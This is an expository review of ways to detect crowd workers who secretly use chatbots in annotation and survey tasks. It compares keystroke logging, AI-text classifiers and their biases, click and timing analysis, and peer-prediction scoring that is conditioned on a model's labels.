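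The safest approach is to collect calibration data on the task itself. A requester could pay workers to write some explanations and copy existing ones, with one group writing first and another copying first. The requester could then train a model on some of the workers' keystroke logs and measure its errors on the rest. The workers would still be copying on instruction, but the length, devices and subject would match those of the real task.

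Rajesh Kumar, a co-author of both the Korean study and the one with four data sets, warns in Ferlazzo (2026), *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, that the method is not ready to decide academic misconduct cases by itself and that researchers still need to test it outside controlled settings. The case for caution is stronger in crowd work, where texts are shorter and there is less control over the worker's equipment.

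### Typing a text and thinking it up

Even a perfect test for transcription would not identify who wrote the text. A worker who drafts an explanation on paper and then types it up is transcribing their own work. Crossley and colleagues describe an experiment by Trezise and colleagues in which 62 people wrote an essay, copied it, and copied someone else's. Free writing had longer pauses and shorter bursts than copying, whether or not the copied words were the typist's own. The MTurk workers in the Stony Brook data were also copying their own texts, and models trained on that data distinguished this copying from composition.

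Typing rhythm can also fail to reveal AI use. A worker can ask a chatbot which of two replies is better and why, then explain the chatbot's choice in their own words. Because the worker is composing the sentences, the log may show the usual pauses and revisions. But the judgment came from the chatbot, and that was the most important part of the task if the requester wanted the worker's opinion.

Typing rhythm is good evidence that a person typed the answer, but only weak evidence that the person composed it. Software can imitate human timing, so rhythm can't conclusively show even that a person did the typing.

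The text that a worker deletes can be more informative than the timing. Suppose a worker types "Reply A is better because it cites a source", then deletes the reason and types "because the source in B does not exist". The worker apparently checked something and changed the argument. A log with many pauses but no changes of substance is weaker evidence that the worker was thinking about the answer. However, many honest comments are too short or simple to need such a change, so its absence should not count against anyone.

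## Classifiers that judge the finished text

A requester who did not log keystrokes can still run a text classifier on the saved answers. The best commercial classifiers have improved greatly since 2023, but most tests of them use text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and few use answers as short as a typical annotation.

### How a classifier reaches its score

The simplest method relies on the tendency of language models to choose likely words. A program passes the answer through a language model of its own and reads off how probable that model considers each word, given the words before it. It then averages the results:

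average surprise = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₙ) ÷ n

Some classifiers use a language model to calculate the probability of each word in a text, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A low average means the words were predictable, which suggests AI text. Researchers call this average the entropy of the text, and *perplexity* is the same quantity on a different scale.

Suppose a worker comments "Reply B is clearer." and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average negative log probability, using natural logs, is 0.87. If the worker instead writes "Reply B is woollier." and the last word has a probability of 0.01, that one word nearly doubles the average to 1.67. In a 100-word answer, the same substitution would raise the average by only 0.03, so the method is much steadier on long texts.

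Normal entropy also depends on the kind of text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured it in Czech. Human texts from a general collection, mostly news and magazines, averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's counterparts averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a cutoff halfway between the first two averages would flag most of them as AI-written.

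Developers of most newer classifiers instead train a neural network on human and AI texts to tell them apart. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, this way. Pangram's developers match human texts with AI texts that closely resemble them, which makes it harder for the network to rely on differences in topic. Epoch AI, a research group, however, says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across the text. Outsiders cannot easily check which description is right because GPTZero is a closed product.

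### Classifiers for a single task

A requester can also train a classifier for a single task, as Veselovsky and colleagues did for medical summaries. Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, built one for each of three open questions in a German survey about same-sex partnerships. The answers are short opinions with reasons, much like annotators' comments. The AI examples were 800 answers per question from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the human examples came from people the researchers had surveyed through Facebook.

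The classifiers caught 97–100% of the AI-written answers in the test set, with a precision of 97–99%. About half the test answers were AI-written. If only 5% had been, the first classifier's precision would have been about 72% at the same error rates.

The larger problem is that the test answers came from the same model and the same prompts as the training answers. The researchers had told Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer like a survey participant, and some of its answers imitated casual speech. The word "is", a colloquial form of the German "ist", was among the strongest signs of AI on the first two questions. The classifiers had probably learned, in part, how Gemini 1.5 Pro imitates casual German. Another model, or the same model with a different prompt, may not use such colloquial forms.

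Al Ali and colleagues measured what happens when the model or the type of text changes. They trained a deliberately simple classifier, based on word counts, on human texts and GPT-4o's counterparts:

| Test texts | Classified correctly |
|---|---:|
| New texts from the same sources, human and GPT-4o | 99.2% |
| AI texts from GPT-4o mini, a related model | 99.0% |
| AI texts from Llama 3.1, another company's model | 73.1% |
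| Human thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 19.8% |

The last row means that the classifier wrongly flagged 80% of the abstracts. A more sophisticated classifier may do better, but a high score on text like its training data would not show whether it does.

Training on several models and questions probably helps. The presentation *Detecting AI-Generated Survey Responses* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025) describes a classifier that NORC, an American survey organization, trained on answers from its own panel and from four language models. The classifier was 99% accurate on a general survey. On technical medical questions, its accuracy fell to between the upper 80s and the mid 90s, and its precision was at most 85.7%. Several unnamed commercial detectors were only 50–75% accurate on the medical answers. NORC was comparing them with its own product, but the result suggests that a general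 detector may not work on specialist text.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (2025) found a smaller gap between a model trained on the lesson's own answers, which was right 80% of the time, and GPTZero, which was right 70% of the time. Some of the answers were labeled "uncertain", so the study lacked firm ground truth for them.

A requester who trains a classifier needs AI examples from the models workers use now, and must replace them as workers change models. Human examples are harder to renew. The safest are answers to the same question from before ChatGPT, but new tasks have none.

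### Human readers and the first detectors

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on the kind of text that crowd studies collect. The test used ten explanations of 47 to 76 words that participants in an earlier experiment had written to justify a rating. ChatGPT wrote ten more from the same instructions, which a commercial tool then reworded.

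Forty-two students, most of them in computer science, judged all 20 texts and were right 76% of the time. They recognized 73% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 21% of the human ones. Seven automatic detectors were wrong in all 70 of their verdicts on the AI texts, which had been reworded. Rewording only partly explains this, because the detectors flagged ChatGPT's original wording in just 7 of 70 verdicts (10%), about the same share as for human texts (7 of 65). Some other detectors could not judge the texts because they required longer ones.

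These results date from June 2023 and are weak evidence about current software. Human readers still make many mistakes. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes an open online test of whether people can spot AI-generated reviews. By July 2026 the average score was 64.8% over 7,066 attempts, compared with 50% for guessing. Experience seems to help. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) cites research by Russell and colleagues in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing were accurate judges.

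Readers may be too suspicious of careful work. In Lebrun and colleagues' experiment, longer human texts were more likely to be mistaken for AI, though there were only ten of them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, most participants whom the human raters suspected but the paste rules had not flagged came from Prolific, where answers were better, so some were probably just good writers.

Other clues require less judgement about style, and one person can point them out to another. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-generated answers, 14 cited strong similarity between different workers' answers, and 14 cited markup, such as the symbols chatbots use to format headings and bold text.

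### Commercial detectors since 2025

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs and news, and on matching passages from four language models. About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words, which makes this test unusually relevant to annotation. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these short passages, so Jabarian and Imas compared only the other two detectors on them.

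Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a short, plain instruction and others in imitation of a particular author.

The figures for short passages below combine the published rates for each type of text:

| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
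|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jabarian and Imas, under 50 words | Pangram | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| | GPTZero | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| Epoch AI, plain instruction | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitation of an author | Pangram | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 18% |

Epoch AI used the same human passages in both conditions. Smaller checks had similar results. Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors. That paper also found that when Originality.ai errs, it tends to label human text as AI.

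These results show that at least one detector can handle short text, contrary to the earlier view that none could. If a worker pastes in a chatbot's plain reply of 40 words, Pangram will probably recognize it. But the rates for short passages come from reviews, blogs and news, and an annotation such as "B is better because it answers the question" leaves far less room for style. Many annotations are also much shorter than 50 words.

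The cutoffs are another reason for caution. Jabarian and Imas's main results use, for each detector and type of text, the cutoff that best separated the human and AI passages in their collection. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A requester without labelled examples cannot tune a detector this way. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, Pangram still missed less than 3% of each model's text, but Originality.ai missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4.

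Two detectors that are accurate in staged tests can still disagree on real text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI labels, even though the comparison counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. The true origin of the articles is unknown, so the comparison cannot show whether Pangram wrongly flagged some of the other 108 or GPTZero missed AI text at a far higher rate than in the staged tests.

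### Answers that are partly AI-written

Many workers use a chatbot to polish an answer they drafted themselves. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took real answers to three surveys from before 2020 and had language models either write new answers or improve the style of the real ones without changing the meaning. They tested six non-commercial detectors. On new answers, the best detector for each survey had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On polished answers, the best AUC was only 0.64 to 0.74.

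The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero have a third verdict, "mixed", but requesters who act on it risk more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the verdict "AI" counted as AI use. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts raised its rate about tenfold.

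A "mixed" verdict is hard to act on when a task's rules allow help with grammar but not with content. The requester cannot treat it as a breach, because the worker may only have polished their own answer. But ignoring "mixed" verdicts means missing workers who had a chatbot write most of the answer and then edited it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes the same difficulty for journals and conferences.

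A worker's answers taken together can reveal patterns that no single answer shows. Wang and colleagues had AI agents imitate individual survey respondents, and existing detectors did little better than guessing at identifying the imitations. But the agents' answers varied less in length than real people's, and the agents left fewer questions blank. A score based on four such features, with five genuine respondents as a reference, caught 27.7% of the imitations at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detector. The score is still too weak to judge an individual worker, and it might work less well for annotation, where instructions such as "write 10 to 50 words" make honest answers more uniform too.

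### Second-language and formal writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. As Al Ali and colleagues recount, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays. Those essays had unusually low perplexity, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation that includes the study. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their words easier to predict.

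Later work suggests that the bias depends on the detector and the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that Czech essays by second-language writers had *higher* entropy than those by native speakers (3.48 against 3.19), because grammatical errors make words less predictable. They tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against second-language writers.

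Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, point out that comparisons like the one from 2023 mix up language with topic, purpose and personal style. They used academic manuscripts by second-language writers, each in two versions, before and after a native speaker edited it. On manuscripts from 2018–2022, which are almost certainly human, 13 freely available detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%:

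| Detector | Original wrongly flagged | Edited version wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same human editing made MAGE less likely to label text as AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. A requester therefore cannot assume that better English will keep a worker from being flagged, or that one detector is fair because another was.

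Short texts may be the worst case. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Nearly all written annotations are shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI gives separate error rates for second-language writers, so the low false positive rates they report may not apply to a workforce that mostly writes in a second language.

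Formal writing also carries a risk of being wrongly flagged. Huang and colleagues found that NORC's classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of respondents with postgraduate degrees, twice the rate for other groups. The wrongly flagged answers averaged 49 words, compared with 9 for correctly classified answers, and repeated more words from the question. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports positive correlations of about 0.3 between the share of academic vocabulary in a text and its scores from both GPTZero and Pangram. Requesters often ask for detailed explanations that refer to the item, so the annotators who follow those instructions best may be the most likely to be falsely accused.

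### Process evidence and classifiers side by side

The two methods differ in most of the ways that matter to a requester:

| | Process evidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the requester needs | A script on the task page before work starts | The finished answers |
| Use on old data | Only where a log exists | Any saved text |
| Causes of false positives | Drafting elsewhere, dictation, word suggestions | Formal or predictable writing, unfamiliar types of text |
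| What it misses | AI text that a worker retypes, AI ideas in the worker's own words | Reworded text, imitated styles, very short answers |
| How it ages | Slowly for pastes and key counts | With each new model and each update to the detector |
| What a worker can contest | A particular event at a particular time | Usually only a score |
| Cost in privacy | Deleted text, pauses, absences, clipboard contents | No extra recording, but an outside company may receive the answers |

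The clearest advantage of classifiers is that they can be run on old data, which also gives requesters a cheap way to check for false positives. If a requester has answers to the same task from before ChatGPT, any flag the classifier raises on them is almost certainly a mistake. Jabarian and Imas put the price of scoring a short passage at $0.0016 for Pangram and $0.0040 for GPTZero, so checking a thousand short answers would cost $1.60 to $4. A keystroke rule can be tested this way only if the requester kept keystroke logs from that period.

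Classifiers go out of date faster than process logs because they depend on how current models write. Companies can also update their detectors without notice, as Epoch AI points out, so the same answer may receive a different verdict a month later. A requester should record the detector's version along with the score. A paste looks the same in the log whichever model wrote the text, but searches for traces of a particular chatbot's website, such as the extra line breaks that ChatGPT once added, can become useless after a redesign.

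More detailed logs intrude more on workers' privacy. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises that metadata about input patterns is usually enough. A requester could, for example, count keystrokes and record the length of each paste without saving the text. But without the text, the requester can't replay the keystrokes or check whether a paste came from the worker's own earlier sentence. Classifiers don't need a log, but some answers contain medical details or other private information that workers may not expect the requester to send to a detection company.

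### What a worker can check

Keystroke logs give a worker more to respond to than a classifier's score does, though they are not quite the "verifiable evidence of cheating" that *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* calls them. A requester can say that 560 characters were pasted at once 40 seconds after the page opened. The worker may remember doing it and may have a dated draft that explains it. If the requester says only that a detector gave the answer a score of 0.97, an honest worker can do little except deny using AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* makes this point about detectors in general, noting that a plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, while an AI detector has no source to show.

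The contrast is much weaker for typing rhythm than for pastes and missing keystrokes. A neural network that classifies inter-key intervals also produces a score without reasons, and few workers could remember why they paused in the middle of a word. Scores from the Duolingo model described earlier are therefore hard to contest, as GPTZero's are, even though the model's input is a keystroke log.

A log is reliable only if the script that produces it records events correctly, and the requester normally keeps the only copy. If the script counts a grammar checker's correction as a paste, the worker has no independent record to show the error. Requesters could make the evidence easier to check by giving workers a copy of their own log and publishing the script.

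The wording of a pasted answer sometimes reveals its source. The answer may contain the label of a button from a chatbot's interface, or five workers may submit the same unusual paragraph. Anyone can check this evidence without relying on a classifier. It is more persuasive than a paste event or a high classifier score alone, but most AI-written answers contain nothing so obvious.

### When the two agree or disagree

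Agreement between a text classifier and a paste-based rule is valuable because the classifier uses the finished text and the rule uses how it was entered. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are AI-made. The rule catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human answers, so it flags 140 AI answers and 40 human ones, a precision of 78%. The requester then runs a classifier that catches 90% of AI answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones on those 180 answers. It flags 126 of the AI answers and about one of the human ones, which raises the precision to 99%.

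That calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. But a worker who drafts in a word processor will trigger the paste rule, and may also write longer, more polished answers, the kind that NORC's classifier tended to flag by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of honest workers who paste, both methods flag four human answers instead of one, and the precision is 97%. In a pool with only 20 AI-made answers, the same error rates would leave about 13 AI answers and five human ones, a precision of 72%. Agreement between the two methods is therefore strong evidence where AI use is common, but can still lead to many false accusations where it is rare.

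NORC added a text detector to other fraud checks on a survey. Eleven of the answers that the detector flagged came from respondents whom earlier checks had already identified as fraudulent. The detector also flagged nine more answers, many of which the earlier checks had missed. These could be additional fraud or the detector's mistakes, and a requester would have to examine each one to find out.

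When the log shows a long paste and the classifier returns "human", the worker may have pasted their own draft or part of the source, or the classifier may have missed AI text. If the script saved the paste, the requester can run the classifier again on the text as it was before the worker edited it.

The opposite conflict occurs when the classifier flags an answer that the worker typed. The worker may have retyped a chatbot's reply or may just write formally. If the log shows changes to the answer's content during typing, it should usually count for more than the classifier's score, but without such changes either explanation is possible.

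If a comment is only five or ten words long, a classifier's "human" label is very weak evidence that a person wrote it, and an unremarkable keystroke log is not much stronger. Both methods will also miss a worker who puts a chatbot's judgement into their own words.

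## Labels and ratings, where almost nothing is typed

A worker who marks a comment as toxic clicks one button, and the click looks the same whether the worker read the comment or asked a chatbot about it. The answer contains no prose for a text classifier to analyze, and entering it produces no keystrokes to time or count.

Some workers use chatbots for labels and ratings. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to records of the studies each worker had completed. ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer in 7,100 submissions. In 52.6% of those, it had helped with a *bounded* answer, such as a choice, a rating or an exact number. Some bounded answers are typed, so the share involving clicks may be lower. Prolific's check for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions.

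### What remains in the log

An annotator can copy a comment, paste it into a chatbot in another tab, read the verdict and click "toxic". The task page can record the copy, the time away from the tab and the click. If this sequence comes before most of a worker's answers, outside help is a likely explanation. Xu and Malkin's main rule for written answers requires both a copy from the page and a paste from outside, so it would miss these workers, who have nothing to paste. A worker who uses a screenshot or a phone leaves even less evidence.

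Two studies of multiple-choice exams looked for such patterns. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) gave 52 students 90 seconds for each of 25 questions and counted text selections, right-clicks and losses of focus on the exam page. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026), also with 25 questions, marked a question as suspicious if the student copied from it, right-clicked or left the page while it was on the screen. Twenty-five students had no suspicious questions, four had one or two, and nobody had three or four, so the researchers set the threshold for "risk" at five.

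Requiring repeated behaviour is sensible, but the researchers did not verify that any student had used AI, so the study gives no error rates. The exam rules also banned all three actions, whereas an annotator may be allowed to look up a slang word before deciding whether a comment is offensive.

Even proof that a worker had opened ChatGPT would not show that it contributed to an answer. The Prolific workers sent it at least one message during 12,564 submissions, but it contributed to an answer in only 57% of them. In the rest, they may have asked about something unrelated or needed help with the instructions. A task page can record only that the worker left, which was already a poor test for written answers. A rule that flags workers only if they leave the page before most answers would also miss occasional use, and 40% of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT.

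Time per item is no easier to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students spent on maths word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, and on problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students gradually became faster on the word problems, by 11.6% relative to the graph problems (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 16.3%). Supervised students showed no such trend. This is good evidence that some students were using AI, but it can't identify which ones, because an 11.6% reduction only shortens a 60-second answer to 53 seconds, and people's times ordinarily differ by much more than that.

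AI help may not save time in annotation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 subjective judgments, some of them with a language model's suggested label on the page. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but they did move their labels towards the model's. The experiment does not directly test secret chatbot use, because the suggestions were provided openly, but it suggests that the labels may contain evidence of AI help even when the timing does not.

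### Tests on labelling tasks

Mouse movements are most informative when the worker uses the mouse to do the work. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 258 workers drew boxes around objects in images. The boxes were more accurate when workers spent longer on them (a correlation of 0.46) and moved the mouse more slowly just before finishing (a correlation of −0.48 between speed and accuracy). A model that used this behaviour and facts about each object separated good boxes from bad ones with 70.0% accuracy, about nine percentage points better than always guessing "good".

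Choosing a label takes only a short mouse movement to a button. Xu and Malkin speculate that annotators might move the pointer towards a chatbot's window, but they did not analyse mouse movements, and most of that movement would happen outside the page. Mouse paths may be more useful for detecting AI agents, which operate the browser themselves.

*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, the 2018 study of relevance judgments on MTurk, suggests that the log of a clicking task contains little information. The best model using only the behaviour of its 106 workers predicted whether a new worker's label was correct with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for always guessing "correct".

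Pei and colleagues had more success detecting a cruder form of cheating. They asked 427 workers to choose the emotion expressed in each line of a dialogue. Their rule flagged a label if the worker had spent less than half a second on it, with no click or key press, and had never moved the focus to any of its buttons. It flagged 54.9% of 49,395 labels. In one case, 14 lines were labeled "neutral" within about a tenth of a second. The researchers examined 200 flagged labels and agreed that 186 (93%) were suspicious. Some of the false alarms came from efficient workers who used a tool to fill in a default answer and then corrected it.

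This rule detects software that fills in the form, but a worker who gets each verdict from a chatbot and clicks the button by hand would pass. None of these labelling studies included workers known to have used a chatbot, so the error rates for detecting chatbot use from clicks, timing and absences are unknown.

*Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) describes a site where people predicted political events and could see a chart of the average forecast. The researchers grouped users by the pages they viewed and found one group who often entered exactly the forecast on the chart. Because the chart was on the same site, the researchers could see who had viewed it and what it contained. A requester today lacks that advantage because a chatbot's answers are not on the task page, but the requester can ask a chatbot to label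 the same items and compare its labels with the workers' labels.

### Scoring workers against one another

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang et al.) measures whether a worker's labels help to predict other workers' labels once the chatbot's labels are known. Simply counting how often a worker agrees with the chatbot would penalize careful workers when the chatbot is usually right. An earlier version of the paper had "LLM-corrupted" in its title instead of "LLM-contaminated".

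Their method belongs to *peer prediction*, a family of scoring rules that compare people's answers with one another when nobody knows the right answers. The simplest rule counts agreements, but it is easy to exploit. If 95% of comments are harmless, someone who clicks "not toxic" every time will agree with most people.

A 2016 method called *correlated agreement* removes the reward for giving every comment the same label. A worker gains a point when their label for a comment matches another worker's label for the same comment, and loses a point when it matches that worker's label for a different comment. Clicking "not toxic" every time earns nothing on average, because it produces both kinds of match equally often.

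Two workers who copy the same chatbot can still score well, because their labels match more often on the same comment than on different ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the requester obtain labels from a language model and compare items only with others to which the model gave the same label. For each item *q* that worker *i* labelled, the calculation is:

1. Look up the model's label for *q*, and call it *k*.
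2. Pick at random another worker, *j*, who also labelled *q*.
3. Pick at random another item, *r*, that *j* labelled and that the model also labelled *k*.
4. Calculate the points for *q*:

points = match(*i*'s label for *q*, *j*'s label for *q*) − match(*i*'s label for *q*, *j*'s label for *r*)

Here "match" is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The worker's score combines the points from all their items:

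score = sum over *k* of [share of items the model labels *k* × *i*'s average points on those items]

With two possible labels, a match normally means that the labels are the same. For a rating scale, the requester can learn from the data which pairs should count. Ratings *a* and *b* match if, among items that the model labelled *k*, workers give the pair to the same item more often than chance would predict:

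P(*a*, *b* | *k*) > P(*a* | *k*) × P(*b* | *k*)

"Slightly better" and "clearly better" might then count as a match.

### Two copiers and two careful workers

In this invented example, four workers label eight comments as toxic (T) or not toxic (N). A and B read the comments. C and D copy their labels from the same model that the requester uses.

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
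| Requester's model | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N |
| A | T | T | N | N | N | N | N | T |
| B | T | T | N | T | N | N | N | T |
| C | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N |
| D | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N |

C and D agree on comment 1, so C gains a point. The model also labelled comments 2, 3 and 4 toxic, and D labelled each of them T, so C is certain to lose that point. The same happens on every comment, so C's score is 0.

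A also gains a point on comment 1, for agreeing with B. But B's labels for comments 2, 3 and 4 are T, N and T, so A loses the point only two times in three and keeps a third of a point on average. Repeating this for all eight comments gives the last row below:

| Measure | A compared with B | C compared with D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement on the same comment | 88% | 100% |
| Correlated agreement, ignoring the model | 0.43 | 0.57 |
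| Score conditioned on the model's labels | 0.42 | 0 |

The copiers do better on the first two measures. Only the third shows that their agreement comes entirely from the model, whereas A and B both noticed something the model missed, such as the toxicity of comment 8.

A careful worker's score also depends on the partner chosen for comparison. If A is randomly paired with C or D, A's expected score is 0 as well, because neither copier's labels ever differ from the model's. Averaged over the three possible partners, A scores only 0.14. A requester therefore can't apply a cutoff from one pool to another with a different share of copiers.

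### What the guarantee assumes

In Zhang and colleagues' model of worker behaviour, each item has a true answer. A worker who makes an effort forms an opinion that is related to the true answer but may be wrong. The worker can also get a label from a chatbot with little effort. The opinion and the chatbot's label are related only through the true answer. The requester sees only what the worker submits.

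A worker follows a *naive strategy* if, on some or all items, they submit a label that does not depend on their own opinion, such as the chatbot's label or a random guess. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a worker's peers are careful, the worker has a higher expected score from careful work than from any naive strategy. The main condition is that, among items to which the requester's model gives the same label, the labels of two careful workers are more strongly related than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful worker. The proof also takes as given which labels count as a match.

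This guarantee does not cover people who form an opinion and then combine it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two workers outscore two honest workers by answering "no" only when both they and their chatbot think the answer is "no". Ruling out such cases requires much stronger conditions, namely that the requester's labels explain nearly all of the relation between the copied labels and the truth, and between one copier's labels and another's. In the researchers' tests, the requester's labels did not explain enough of either relation, even when everyone used the same model, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

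Zhang and colleagues consider such blending complex and impractical. That seems right for a deliberate scheme to raise one's score, but it is ordinary to look at a chatbot's answer before deciding. The 410 annotators who saw suggestions were influenced in much the same way.

### Results with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In the first, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and each worker judged an average of 73 comments. In the second, Prolific workers compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Two ordinary workers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons, and each person judged an average of about 180.

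The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a language model's answer on every item, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the average AUC, which here is the chance that a real worker outscores a cheater, when the copiers and the requester both used GPT-4.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned on GPT-4 |
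|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Dawid–Skene, a standard method from 1979, estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together. Conditioning on the model's labels improved on correlated agreement slightly for the social media comments and much more for preferences. It also made the results more dependable. In the worst tenth of the simulated pools, the AUC for preferences was 0.77 or lower with conditioning. Without it, the AUC was 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing.

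With four other models in place of GPT-4, the conditioned score had an average AUC of 0.78 to 0.93, but it was not always the best method. When the cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on the preference task, Dawid–Skene reached 0.96 and the conditioned score 0.91.

The requester does not need the model to label every item. With 15% of workers copying, model labels for half the items were enough to beat correlated agreement in all but one combination of task and model.

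The main condition for the guarantee also held in every test where the copiers and the requester used the same model, except the test of GPT-4 on preferences. There, even after conditioning on a third run, labels from two GPT-4 runs were more strongly related than labels from two people (0.256 against 0.225, where 0 means no relation). The method still worked fairly well in that test, probably because copiers were a minority and the score usually compared them with real people.

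These results are encouraging, but the AUC covers all three kinds of cheater, so it does not measure how well the method finds copiers alone. The simulated copiers also never used their own judgment, which makes them easier to catch than people who ask a chatbot about a few hard items. If copied labels add no information beyond the requester's model, a worker who copies a tenth of their labels loses only about a tenth of their expected score.

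### Who gets the wrong score

A careful worker who reaches the same conclusions as the model gets the same score as one who copies it. If a fifth worker had read all eight comments in the example and agreed with the model each time, that worker's labels would match C's and score 0. Such agreement is most likely when items have clear answers that both people and models get right, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the method for subjective tasks and for work where human experts set the standard.

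Better models make the problem worse. The five models in the tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger one may predict people's labels so well that careful workers' answers add little to its predictions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much more accurate than people, any remaining agreement among the workers may consist of shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

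A worker with unusual opinions can score badly too. Suppose one annotator recognizes a coded insult that the model and the other workers all miss. Labelling comments that contain it as toxic adds information but earns no points, because no other worker gives them that label. This is a serious drawback for a requester who wants a range of views.

The opposite error occurs when workers copy a model that the requester did not query. If C and D had both used a second model that disagreed with the requester's on comments 2, 3 and 6, they would have scored 0.58 against each other, more than the 0.42 for A and B. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each model workers might be using and keeping the lowest. This worked in a simulation where copiers chose between two models and the requester had labels from both, but it can't correct for a model the requester hasn't included.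 The problem is smaller if every copier uses a different model, because their labels are less alike and older methods can pick them out as outliers.

The method also needs enough overlap between workers. It can't produce a score if only one worker labels each item. With two workers, each item allows only one comparison, and a careful worker whose partner copied the model will score around 0. Short batches add random error. If each match in the calculation has a 50% chance of occurring, a copier's score has a standard error of about 0.16 after 20 items and 0.05 after 180.

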